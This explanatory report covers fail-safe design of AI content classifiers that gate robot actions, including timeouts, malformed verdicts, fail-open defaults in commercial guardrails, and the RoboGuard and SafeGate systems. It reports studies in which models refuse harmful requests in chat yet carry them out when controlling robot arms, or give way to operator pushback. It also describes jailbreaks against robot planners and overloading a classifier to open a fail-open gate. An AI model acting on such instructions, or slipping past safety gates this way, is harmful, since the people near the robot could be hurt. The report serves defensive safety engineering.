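# Fail-safe design of AI content classifiers that control robot actions

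## What a content classifier does in a robot, and the ways it can fail

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language. A language model, often one that also takes in images, turns a request such as "make the tea" into steps, and other software turns the steps into movement. Developers sometimes add a second model, called a content classifier, to check the first. It reads an instruction, a plan or a description of an action, sometimes with camera images, and judges whether it is acceptable. Its verdict may be a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score that the software compares with a threshold. Fail-safe design aims to bring the robot to whatever physical state does least harm when a part such as this classifier breaks or works badly.

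### One instruction, from the user to the motors

Suppose a user asks a robot arm on a kitchen counter to pour hot water from a kettle into a mug. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy research on robots of this kind, divides the system into seven modules, and the request involves all of them. The perception module turns camera images into a description of the scene. In the planning module, a model called the planner breaks the request into steps: grasp the kettle, carry it over the mug, tilt it, bring it upright, and set it down. A policy module turns each step into an executable action, a control module works out joint motions that the arm can physically make, and an execution module drives the motors. Middleware, such as the widely used ROS 2, carries messages between the parts. The seventh module is everything off the robot that supports it, including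 cloud services and the network connection to them.

The kitchen arm also has a gate, which is a point in the software where an action cannot proceed without permission. The gate sits just after the planner. For each step, the gate sends a short description and the current camera image to a content classifier on a remote server. If the classifier returns "safe", the gate passes the step on towards the motors.

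The remote server is a realistic assumption. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that many robot foundation models are too large to run fully on the robot and rely on cloud computation. A large classifier has the same problem, so every step of the pour depends on a round trip over a network.

Some checking models advise the planner instead of controlling a gate. In *EMBGuard* (2026), a system for household robot plans, one prompt to the planner includes a guardrail's risk assessment and an instruction to deal with any hazard before continuing the task. This works only to the extent that the planner follows the advice, whereas a gate blocks the action regardless of what the planner outputs next.

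### Meaning, and motion

Robots had safety protections long before they used language models. Collision avoidance keeps a robot's arm from hitting a cupboard, and force limits keep it from crushing a hand. Sinha and colleagues call this older kind of safety "physical safety" and define it as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states. Engineers can describe these states by positions, speeds and forces, and decades of mathematical work let them give strong assurances that a robot will avoid them.

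A content classifier evaluates meaning instead. Suppose the user asks the arm to lower a phone into a bowl of water. The motion is gentle, stays inside the workspace, and causes no collision. The same motion would be harmless with a spoon, but water can damage a phone, and limits on speed or force can't account for that. Sinha and colleagues call this semantic safety. Their examples of hazards include leaving a blanket on a space heater and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They add that the boundary between the two kinds of safety is blurry. In the hot water example, whether the tilt is acceptable depends on both the kettle's angle and whether a mug or a child's hand is under the spout.

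A robot can have motion limits but no check on whether its actions are harmful. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, studied Inspect Robots, an open-source framework for running AI models on robots. Its built-in "safety approvers" only restrict movements that are too fast or out of bounds, so they would not stop an arm from slowly putting a phone in water within its permitted range.

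### Why the planner's own refusals are not enough

A separate classifier might seem redundant when the planner is a frontier language model, since these models already refuse many harmful requests in conversation.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested whether those refusals persist when the model controls a robot. They built five tasks in which carrying out the instruction would be harmful. One involved a knife and a baby doll. The others looked mundane: a pressurized can and a hot burner, a screwdriver and a toaster, two cleaning products that react with each other, and a lithium power bank and a pot of water, similar to the phone in the bowl. They gave seven frontier models the same tasks and changed only the interface. In the text version, a user named the objects and asked for step-by-step instructions. In the robot versions, the model either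 wrote code for the arm or used camera images to command gripper positions or joint angles.

In text, the models refused 73% of requests. The refusal rate fell to 25% when they wrote robot code and to 19% when they commanded the gripper in simulation. Six of the models then controlled a physical two-armed robot, where they refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. Three of those six also used joint control and refused 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on the physical robot.

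Missing information does not explain the drop. When the models read in a text prompt that they were controlling a robot, they declined the power-bank task in 68 of 70 samples. They never declined it when they had the same list of objects and were actually commanding the simulated gripper. Most refusals on the physical robot came at the start of a task, which also matters for gate design. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals came partway through, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first camera frame. Sun and colleagues infer that the models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. They also list weaknesses in their study: each task had a single wording, the number of trials per combination was small, and a language model labelled the simulated results.

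Grover's experiment suggests one reason for the gap. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, controlled a low-cost arm through three household tasks with obvious hazards. It attempted the harm in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover showed it the opening camera frames of the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15, and it accepted all 15 harmless variants. The ordinary control loop had prompted it only for the next motion. Grover tested this check on recorded frames, with one model and one robot, so nobody yet knows how it performs inside a live loop. The check also uses the same model as the planner, so both could miss a hazard that the model fails to recognize (a common-cause failure).

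In a larger study, *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction was harmless but the scene contained a hazard. Across all six models, the share of episodes with unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the model controlled a simulated arm. The whole rise came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. The three closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, showed no measurable increase, which appears to conflict with Grover's 15 trials. A difference between the set-ups may explain this. Alt's robot could speak to its operator and could stop at any point, while Grover's loop allowed an early exit only for goals that "cannot be achieved". Neither study tested that explanation.

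Even the better planners in Alt's study had faults that a designer would have to work around. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original unsafe instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes of continuous control, but it gave way in 54 more after the operator pushed back without adding any information about the hazard. The two GPT models never gave way, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished. Failed robot movements account for some of the unfinished tasks across the six models. Alt suggests, among other remedies, a monitor that checks each pour or placement against the records of what the containers hold. Such a monitor is a gate, and if it reads only the action and the scene, an operator's reassurance is not part of its input.

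A planner's refusals are useful, but they vary with the model, the interface and the persistence of the person asking. This variation is the reason to add a separate classifier. It also means that much depends on the classifier, which can fail in its own ways.

### Five failures

| Failure | What it looks like on the kitchen arm | Can the gate's software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The server is down, and nothing comes back | Yes, with a timer |
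| Late answer | "Safe" arrives four seconds after the request, and by then someone has moved the mug | Yes, if the gate sets a deadline and tracks which request each answer belongs to |
| Malformed output | A paragraph of kitchen advice arrives where the software expects one word | Yes, if it checks the answer against the expected format |
| Degraded operation | "Safe" arrives on time, but from a weaker backup model, or from a request that lost its image | Only if something besides the verdict reports the model and inputs used |
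| Wrong verdict | "Safe" arrives on time from a healthy classifier that misjudged the scene | No |

When the deadline passes, a late answer looks the same as no answer, but it can do damage if it arrives later. Suppose the gate has stopped waiting for an answer about "carry the kettle over the mug" and has since sent a request about "tilt the kettle". If the "safe" for the first step then arrives, the software may treat it as permission for the second, unless each answer carries the number of its request.

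Language models do not always keep to a required format. A strict check easily catches malformed output, but programmers are tempted to write code that searches the reply for a usable word, which easily misses it. For example, a search for "safe" will find a match in "unsafe" and in "this is not safe".

Degraded operation is harder to detect because the classifier still returns readable verdicts, even though an input is missing, a weaker model has taken over, or accuracy has dropped below the level the developers saw in testing. The classifier can return "safe" whether or not it received the image. Detecting the problem therefore requires evidence beyond the verdict, such as the time stamp of the image or the version of the model that answered. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the basic vocabulary of dependable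 systems engineering, which similarly distinguishes failures that a system signals to its users from failures that it does not.

A classifier can return a wrong verdict even when it has received everything it needs and answers promptly in the right format. It may let a hazard through, or it may produce a false block, which is the refusal of an acceptable action. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes how compound instructions produce both errors. If the user says "fill the mug, then rinse my phone in what's left", a single verdict on the whole sentence either allows the robot to rinse the phone or stops it from filling the mug. Developers can estimate how often wrong verdicts occur by testing before the robot goes into use, but the gate cannot detect them while the robot is acting.

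### Fail-closed, fail-open and fail-safe

A gate is fail-closed if it refuses permission when it has no valid verdict, and fail-open if it lets the action go ahead. Both terms describe only whether the gate permits the action, and they apply only to failures that the software has detected. A fail-closed gate therefore offers no protection against a mistaken "safe" verdict that arrives on time and in the correct format.

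An electric door lock shows how fail-safe differs from fail-secure. iDigHardware's *fail safe vs fail secure when and where* (2012, since updated) explains that when the power goes off, a "fail secure" lock stays locked from the outside, while a "fail safe" lock unlocks. Staying locked protects the property behind the door, but people may need to get through it, for example if they are in a smoke-filled stairwell and must re-enter the building to find another way out. Most electric locks let people leave from the inside in either case, so the choice mainly affects who can get in. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a *fail secure* system keeps its secure state but the failure may still cause damage, while a *fail safe* system prevents damage to data, property and life but security may suffer.

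The state that does least harm depends on the door, though, and locking is not always the choice that favours property. An electric strike, the part of the frame that holds a door's latch, must be fail secure on a fire door because the door has to stay latched in a fire.

In computer security, "fail-safe" has the opposite meaning from the locksmith's. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for protecting information in computers, including one they called fail-safe defaults. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and identify the conditions that permit it, instead of allowing access by default and listing what to exclude. In the terms used for gates, that is fail-closed. They argued that a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism that excludes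 tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The same principle applies to the kitchen arm. Suppose one programmer writes a gate that stops a step only when the classifier's verdict is "unsafe", and another writes a gate that passes a step only when the verdict is "safe". A software update then changes the labels to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The second gate now blocks every step, so the arm stops working and its owner complains the same day. The first gate now passes every step, including unsafe ones, but its owner has no reason to suspect a fault because the arm still pours tea as before.

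So the gate should fail closed. That is more or less enough for a computer file, since a file that nobody may open stays where it is. It is enough for the arm only if the arm has not yet picked up the kettle.

Suppose the connection drops while a robot arm is pouring boiling water from a kettle into a mug, and the gate refuses permission for the next step. If the arm freezes, the mug overflows. If the motors lose power, the arm may sag while holding a full kettle, unless it has brakes. If the arm retreats to its resting position, it may carry boiling water past someone standing nearby. These are all possible fallback actions, which are what the robot does when permission is refused or missing, and a refusal alone doesn't specify which one to use. The best option here is probably to bring the kettle upright and hold it still over the counter, but bringing it upright was the next step in the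 plan, which the gate has just refused.

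## Timeouts and unreadable verdicts in PolicyGuard and commercial gateways

The gate's software has to detect that it has no valid verdict before anyone can choose what the arm should do with the kettle. Developers of text products have documented this step in some detail. Their gates check prompts and software commands, not movements, but they also send each item to a classifier, wait for the reply, read it, and then permit or refuse the item.

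### PolicyGuard

People who use AI coding agents sometimes paste passwords, customer records or unreleased plans into their prompts. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a gate that reads each prompt before it reaches the coding model. The gate does not control a robot. A language model with 20 billion parameters classifies the prompt according to a 106-line policy in ordinary language. It has to return a single object in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with one of three decisions: ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW.

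Apart from an actual BLOCK verdict, four kinds of error make the gate block the prompt:

- The classifier does not respond before the timeout, which is 10 seconds by default.
- The reply is not valid JSON, or contains no recognised decision.
- The service fails, for example because of a network fault or a rejected login.
- The decision has a value that is not on the list.

Park and colleagues justify this by comparing the harm each error does. A missed password is an irreversible leak, while a false block "merely inconveniences the developer". That reasoning works because a blocked prompt stays on the developer's screen. There is no equally harmless way to refuse a command to a robot arm holding a tilted kettle. A robot designer can therefore use PolicyGuard's method of detecting a missing verdict, but not its assumption that refusal does little harm.

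On a test set of 927 prompts, the classifier was right 96.8% of the time, with REVIEW counted as a block. It missed 13 of the 368 prompts it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 17 of the other 559. It made no mistakes on a separate set of 217. Half the replies arrived within 669 milliseconds and 95% within 2,397, so the 10-second timeout leaves a wide margin. All the prompts were synthetic, though, and nobody has yet tested the classifier against a determined attacker.

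The measured figures describe a more lenient gate than the fail-closed one in the design. Of the 927 replies, 93 were not valid JSON, and the gate's own rule would have blocked all 93. The evaluation instead recovered decisions from them by what Park and colleagues call "fallback extraction", and the published accuracy includes those decisions. Park and colleagues don't explain how the extraction worked, though it may only have stripped stray text from around a good JSON object. If the 93 replies were spread evenly across the test set, a gate that followed the written rule would have wrongly blocked about 13% of the harmless prompts instead of 3%.

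Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem when Park and colleagues ran the same policy on them, returning valid JSON every time. But they missed 10.3% and 13.6% of the prompts they should have stopped, compared with 3.5% for the main classifier. Llama 3.1 8B was worse on both counts, with 15.5% of replies malformed and 35.9% of sensitive prompts missed. Keeping to a format and judging content well are separate abilities, so a designer has to test for both.

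### What commercial gateways do when a check fails

Companies also sell checks of this kind, usually called guardrails. Many run inside a gateway, a service between an application and the models or tools it calls. Vendors' documentation shows that they disagree about what should happen when a guardrail breaks. TrueFoundry offers three modes. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* covers Acteon, a gateway for actions such as sending messages, and cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* covers a plugin that connects the Prisma AIRS security scanner to OpenClaw, an AI agent. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter in its Azure OpenAI service. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describe checks that plug into the LiteLLM gateway.

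| Product | Behaviour when the check fails | Default |
|---|---|---|
| TrueFoundry | "Enforce" blocks; "Enforce But Ignore On Error" and "Audit" let the request through | The operator picks a mode |
| Acteon, from Penserai | `fail_open = false` blocks; `true` lets the action through | Closed |
| Prisma AIRS plugin, from cdot65 | `fail_closed: true` blocks; `false` lets the request through | Closed |
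| Azure OpenAI filter, from Microsoft | The request completes without filtering, and the response carries an error object | Open |
| Gray Swan Cygnal in LiteLLM | `fail_open: true` lets the request through; `false` fails it | Open |
| Fiddler, service unreachable | `unreachable_fallback` set to `fail_closed` blocks; `fail_open` lets the request through | Closed |
| Fiddler, detector fails inside the service | `failure_mode` set to `closed` blocks; `open` lets the request through | Open |

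Defaults vary even within one gateway, so an engineer can't assume that two guardrails behave the same way. In LiteLLM, Cygnal fails open, while XecGuard, according to LiteLLM's documentation, fails closed unless the operator changes a setting.

TrueFoundry's "Enforce" and "Enforce But Ignore On Error" modes both block a request when the guardrail finds a violation. If the guardrail itself fails, "Enforce" still blocks the request, while "Enforce But Ignore On Error" lets it through. "Audit" only logs violations and never blocks requests. TrueFoundry calls "Enforce But Ignore On Error" the "safest default" because it keeps the customer's application running during an outage at the guardrail's provider. It recommends "Enforce" for operators who need strict compliance. According to TrueFoundry's November 2025 documentation, requests continued by default after any guardrail error.

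Penserai's Acteon also failed open by default up to version 0.1.x. It now fails closed, on the grounds that an operator who turns on a safety check expects actions to be blocked when the check can't be completed. Penserai still allows failing open where a missed action would be worse than a missed hazard, and asks the operator to write the reason in the configuration file.

That criterion makes sense for a robot, but a single fail-open or fail-closed setting can't meet it. On the kitchen arm, failing to carry out "bring the kettle upright" does more harm than missing a hazard, while failing to carry out "tilt the kettle" does almost none. If the gate fails open for both steps, the arm starts pours that nobody has checked, and if it fails closed for both, a pour can keep running. The robot needs a separate setting for each action, or perhaps for each physical state.

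Some products also don't report the failure to the software that has to handle it. If one of Fiddler's detectors times out while `failure_mode` is open, the service returns "NONE" with a normal success code. It also returns "NONE" when it has checked the text and found nothing. A downstream gate can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't fail closed on the timeout even if its programmer wants it to. Fiddler tells security-sensitive customers to set both of its options to closed.

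If Microsoft's Azure filter is down or too slow, the request still completes with the usual success code, but the response includes an error message indicating that the contents were not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. Its own example of a response to text that passed the filter contains no filtering details, so a program that follows these examples can detect a failure only by looking for the error message. Without that check, the program stops a step only on an "unsafe" verdict, and it appears to work correctly until the filter goes down.

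The Prisma AIRS plugin handles this better. When a scan fails in fail-closed mode, the plugin returns a "block" result in the category "scan-failure" and leaves every detection flag (malicious code, toxic content and so on) set to false. Later parts of the software can therefore distinguish a failed scan from a detected threat. OpenAI makes the same distinction in Codex, its coding agent, where an automatic reviewer approves or denies certain actions. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

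A robot's planner would benefit from the same information. After a real "unsafe" verdict, it should look for another way to do the task or give up. After a timeout, the gate still withholds permission, but the plan may be good, and abandoning it for an improvised alternative could make things worse.

None of these settings helps if the check never starts. The Prisma AIRS plugin has a "probabilistic" mode, in which the agent's model decides whether to request a scan. This mode cannot be combined with `fail_closed: true`. cdot65 explains that if the model skips the scan during an outage, there is no failed scan to trigger the block. TrueFoundry's gateway also skips output guardrails when a model's response is streamed to the user piece by piece, because the guardrails need the complete text.

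TrueFoundry runs some checks on a prompt while the model is working on it, and cancels the model's work if a check fails. This saves time and does no harm, since nobody has seen the answer yet. Its checks on tool calls, which are commands that an agent sends to other software, finish before the tool runs. A robot gate also has to finish its check before the robot acts, because an arm can't take back water it has already poured from a kettle.

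### A strict rule for reading verdicts

When a reply arrives before the deadline, the gate must still turn it into permission or refusal. A safe way to do this is to fix the list of labels in advance and have the software recognize a reply only if all of it exactly matches a label. The gate then permits the action only for the one label that means "allow", and refuses it for any other label or an unrecognized reply.

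A gate that searches the reply for a familiar word treats some plausible replies from the kitchen arm's classifier very differently:

| Reply | Gate that searches for "safe" | Gate that requires exactly "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| safe | Permits | Permits |
| unsafe | Permits | Refuses |
| This is not safe. | Permits | Refuses |
| I can't tell if this is safe without the image. | Permits | Refuses |
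| acceptable | Refuses | Refuses |
| (an empty reply) | Refuses | Refuses |

A programmer who notices the second row may first search for "unsafe", which fixes that row but not the next two. Changing the labels helps somewhat. PolicyGuard's ALLOW and BLOCK don't contain each other, but a search for "ALLOW" would still match if a model writes "DISALLOW". A model might also copy out PolicyGuard's instructions, which contain the line "ALLOW|BLOCK|REVIEW", and a search would then find all three decisions. Labels unrelated to safety can have the same problem. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* asks for the verdict "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", and a search for "correct" would match both.

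Exact matching rejects harmless variants, such as "Safe." with a capital letter and a full stop. The designer can allow for some variants in advance, for example by ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, and can add others to the list after seeing them in tests. The software should not guess what an unrecognized verdict means while the robot is running.

A classifier that returns a score needs an equally strict rule. LiteLLM accepts a reply from Cygnal only if it is a JSON object that reports no error and contains a violation score between 0 and 1. Missing scores, scores written as text, scores outside the range and the special value NaN ("not a number") all count as failed checks. In most programming languages, "score ≥ 0.5" is false when the score is NaN, so a gate that blocks only when that comparison is true would treat NaN as a low score. LiteLLM catches the error, but `fail_open`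 is true by default, so it logs the failure and lets the request through anyway. Strict validation blocks these requests only if the gate also fails closed.

When a classifier has more than two labels, the designer has to decide how each one affects the gate. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a system of guardrails for groups of AI agents, has four decisions. ALLOW lets an event through, CONFIRMATION pauses it until a user approves, and BLOCK stops it. REFLECTION sends feedback to the agent but does not hold the event back. That may be reasonable for an email draft, but the kitchen arm would keep tilting the kettle while the planner received feedback about the child's hand. A robot gate should therefore treat REFLECTION as a refusal. When several guardrails disagree, *MAS-Guard* applies the most restrictive decision, so it does not need another model to resolve the disagreement.

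Developers can prevent most malformed output at the source. Many model providers offer constrained output, in which the software that runs the model allows it to generate only text that fits a given template. OpenAI's code-review guide does this with a file that describes the required format. A template with two possible values, "safe" and "unsafe", removes the stray paragraph of kitchen advice from the list of things that can go wrong. (It does less for systems in which a model writes the safety rules themselves, since a rule can fit the template and still make no sense.)

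Constrained output can hide a classifier's uncertainty. A classifier that would have written "I can't tell if this is safe without the image" now has to choose one of the two labels. The gate could have detected that sentence as malformed and refused the action, but it can't detect a forced "safe". A third label for "cannot judge" lets the classifier report its uncertainty. PolicyGuard's REVIEW label, which the policy reserves for cases that depend on missing context, serves this purpose. A classifier may not use such a label when it should, so it is worth testing with the image deliberately removed.

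Software that must choose between two labels can badly misread a guard's verdict. Before a language model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every possible token a score. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes an experiment in which software read two text guards' verdicts directly from these scores, without parsing any text, and recorded a block whenever the "unsafe" label outscored the "safe" one. One guard wrote two line breaks before its verdict, but the software read the scores at the first position, where neither label had any real chance of appearing. One label still outscored the other, so the software always obtained a verdict, and it recorded a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

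*Unread or Unenforced?* adds up the probabilities of the two labels to check whether the model was about to give a verdict. If the total is close to 1, it was, and if not, the result counts as a format failure. The experiment applied this check to the average over each run, but a robot's gate could apply it to every verdict and refuse permission whenever the total is low.

### What failing closed costs over a whole task

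A robot asks for permission many times in one task, so even rare failures add up. Suppose each call to the classifier fails with probability p, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A single call then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n calls in a task succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Pouring two mugs of tea takes the kitchen arm ten steps. If 0.5% of calls fail, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. Longer tasks and less reliable classifiers do much worse:

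| Failures per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

Here p includes every failure that makes the gate refuse, including malformed replies. If p is 10%, the share of PolicyGuard's replies that were not valid JSON, a strict gate would interrupt about 65% of ten-step tasks. False blocks add up in the same way. PolicyGuard's 3% false-block rate would interrupt about a quarter of ten-step tasks even if every reply arrived on time and in valid JSON, provided the errors were independent. Frequent interruptions are also a safety problem, because the owner of an arm that keeps stopping will be tempted to switch the gate off.

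The deadline sets part of p, because every reply that misses it is a failure. Suppose a robot's classifier had the same response times as PolicyGuard's. A deadline of 2.4 seconds would cut off about 5% of replies, and the table shows what that does to ten calls: 40% of tasks meet at least one timeout. A longer deadline cuts off fewer replies but makes the robot wait. PolicyGuard waits up to 10 seconds by default, Fiddler 12, and LiteLLM's Cygnal check 30. Those are reasonable limits for somebody at a keyboard. They are also reasonable for an arm whose kettle is still on the counter, but in 10 seconds a tilted kettle can overfill a mug. It follows that one deadline for the whole robot is a poor choice. (A verdict can also meet its deadline and still be out of date by the time the arm moves.)

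Retries are the usual way to reduce p. If 0.5% of calls fail independently and the gate retries each failed call once, both attempts fail only 0.0025% of the time, and the chance of an interruption in ten calls drops from 4.9% to 0.025%. The attempts have to share one deadline, because three attempts of 10 seconds each amount to a 30-second timeout, regardless of the configured value. ngrok's gateway, which forwards requests to AI providers, sets such limits. When a busy provider responds with a retry delay, the gateway waits only if the delay is 5 seconds or less and still fits within the total timeout. It retries the same provider at most twice per request.

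A gate should retry a failed call but not an "unsafe" verdict. That verdict is a valid answer, and retrying until the classifier returns "safe" gives every hazard several chances to get through. If a classifier missed 3.5% of hazards on each independent attempt, three attempts would miss about 10%. In practice a model tends to repeat its answer to the same question, so the miss rate would probably rise less than that, but it would still rise. For the same reason, a model that returns malformed output may well make the same formatting error on a retry.

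Retries can also produce two answers. Suppose the first request about "tilt the kettle" times out, the retry returns "unsafe", and then a late "safe" arrives for the first request. The gate can discard any answer to a request it has given up on, or follow *MAS-Guard* and keep the more restrictive answer, but it should never simply keep the latest one.

### Outages

The calculation assumed that failures are independent, but during an outage they are not. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services became slow or unavailable at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, and the last of them fully recovered at 7:38 p.m. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the whole outage to one new service, which engineers had installed to collect measurements from Kubernetes, the software that manages OpenAI's groups of servers. The new service made every server run resource-intensive operations at once,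 which overloaded the part of Kubernetes that administers each group. OpenAI's other services relied on that part to find one another on the network, so they began to fail.

The change had passed its test on a smaller group of servers because the fault appeared only above a certain size. As the change spread, stored network addresses kept everything running for a while, which hid the fault. OpenAI's engineers found the cause within minutes but could not remove it because the overload had locked them out of the controls they needed.

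Suppose this was the only failure in a year and that every call failed for the full 4 hours and 22 minutes. The average failure rate would be about 0.05%. If failures were independent at that rate, about 0.5% of ten-call tasks would be interrupted. But the failures all happen together, so if each task lasted a few minutes, only about 0.05% would be interrupted. An outage therefore interrupts fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but the interruptions are much more severe. Every call fails, so retrying within a few seconds does not help. Every robot that depends on the service loses its verdicts at the same moment, whatever it is holding, and gets no new ones for hours.

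Designers have to plan for long outages that affect many robots at once. A fallback action that works for ten seconds, such as holding a full kettle in the air, may not work for an afternoon. One staff member can help one stranded robot, but not forty. OpenAI reported that some groups of servers stayed degraded during recovery because many services tried to download resources at once. Robots that all retry when service returns could cause a similar overload, so engineers usually add a random delay to each retry.

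Anyone who can slow the classifier by deliberately overloading it can also open a fail-open gate. Penserai therefore advises operators to set their first alarm on the number of failed checks, not refusals. In a fail-open gate, refusals may stay level or even fall while unchecked actions go through. Acteon counts failed checks the same way whether the gate then blocks or permits the action.

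## Malformed rules and plans in RoboGuard and SafeGate

RoboGuard and SafeGate are safety systems for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In both, a language model writes rules or a list of hazards for the task, and conventional software uses them to decide whether the robot may act. People can read this output, and software can test a plan against it exactly. It gives the software much more to check than a one-word verdict would, but it also gives the model many more ways to make a mistake, and software can detect only some of those mistakes.

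### A rule about the kettle

RoboGuard's rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over a sequence of steps. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at each step. For the kitchen arm, `tilt_kettle` could be true whenever the arm is tilting the kettle, and `mug_under_spout` whenever the mug is in place. The symbol `G` means "at every step", `F` means "at some step, now or later", `!` means "not", and `->` means "if … then". The documentation for Spot, the software library that RoboGuard uses for temporal logic, has the example of a light that should be on whenever a door is open. A rule for the arm can take the same form:

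`G(tilt_kettle -> mug_under_spout)`

In words, at every step, if the arm is tilting the kettle, the mug is under the spout.

Software can convert this rule into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. This one needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept" and reads the plan one step at a time. Any step that tilts the kettle with no mug under the spout moves it to "broken", and nothing moves it back. If it is still in "kept" after the last step, the plan passes. The plan "grasp, carry, tilt, bring upright, set down" passes as long as the mug is in place at the third step. If the planner swaps "carry" and "tilt", the plan fails. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same plan and rule always produce the same result.

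### How RoboGuard works

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which was tested on a wheeled robot. The robot's planner builds plans from a short list of functions, such as `goto` (drive to a place) and `inspect` (look at an object). Before the robot starts work, a designer supplies a description of these functions and some general rules in ordinary language. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas.

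In the first stage, a language model applies the general rules to the current scene. It receives the robot's map, which lists nearby places and objects and the links between them. It does not receive the user's instruction, so the instruction can't cause it to drop a rule. The model reasons step by step and writes temporal-logic rules with a short explanation of each. If the map shows a person at a place called `sidewalk_2`, "do not harm anyone" may become `G(!goto(sidewalk_2))`, meaning that the robot must never drive there. Software then joins all the rules into one formula, which holds only if every rule holds.

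In the second stage, software translates the plan into atomic propositions without using a language model, then runs it through an automaton built from the formula. If the plan passes, the robot may carry it out unchanged. If it fails, Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard produces a plan that follows the original as far as the rules allow. Their published algorithm, however, discards the whole plan and returns the safety formula in its place. The robot can satisfy a formula such as `G(!goto(sidewalk_2))` by standing still or by driving anywhere else, so another part of the system has to choose what the robot does.

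Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage's result always satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposed. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover whether the formula is the right one. If the model leaves out a rule in the first stage, the second stage can work perfectly and still pass a harmful plan.

### RoboGuard's results

The simulated tests used seven kinds of harmful request in ten wordings each, across three sets of randomized surroundings, for 210 trials per type of attack. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the rule writer. Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost all plainly worded requests. With jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, it produced harmful plans in up to 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Attackers who could observe RoboGuard's decisions and adapt to them succeeded 2.5% of the time, and 5.2%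 of the time when they could also read its rules and map.

In a physical robot test with 35 harmful requests, every jailbreak succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. The robot also completed all its safe tasks with RoboGuard running, in simulation and in the physical test. But the physical test included only ten safe tasks, so the false-block rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

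In the office-building simulations, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 12.8% when Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the rules, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. The second stage was the same throughout, so the additional successful attacks came from worse rules written in the first stage.

Taheri and colleagues reran the RoboGuard benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in place of GPT-4o. RoboGuard let 10% of attacks through and had a task success rate of 73%. A simpler baseline, in which a model judges a single plan, let 3% through and had a task success rate of 86%. The test used only 70 requests, so the difference is between seven successful attacks and two. Taheri and colleagues were also testing a competing system of their own, which let no attacks through and had a task success rate of 100%.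 Still, the result is a reason to doubt that formal logic makes a guardrail safer when a different model writes the rules.

### SafeGate's check and its contracts

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, April 2026) introduced SafeGate. Before any planner works on the user's command, a language model receives it with a description of the scene, the robot's limits, and any available information about the user. The model looks for hazards in the command alone, then in the command given the scene, then in the command given the user. Each time, it considers four categories: physical harm, psychological harm, the robot's own limits, and dangerous after-effects. The categories draw on two international safety standards, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 12100 for machinery.

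The model records how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it, and it lists any missing information. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a library written by people. A template contains the conditions that prevent one type of hazard, with blanks for the objects involved. Conventional software makes the decision by going through these rules in order and stopping at the first that applies:

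1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that the robot cannot prevent.
2. Defer if it is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if critical information is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure whether it has identified a critical hazard correctly.
6. Otherwise, authorize the command.

When SafeGate defers, it asks the user a question or, if a template is missing, asks for a new one. When it authorizes a command, it fills in the templates and combines them into a task safety contract. The contract contains invariants, which must hold in every state; guards, which must hold before a particular action; and abort conditions, which stop the robot if they become true. A short contract for pouring hot water might look like this:

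| Part of the contract | When SafeGate checks it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | After every action | The kettle is upright, or the mug is under its spout |
| Guard on "tilt the kettle" | Before that action | The mug is empty and under the spout |
| Abort condition | Before and after every action | A person's hand is within 20 centimetres of the spout |

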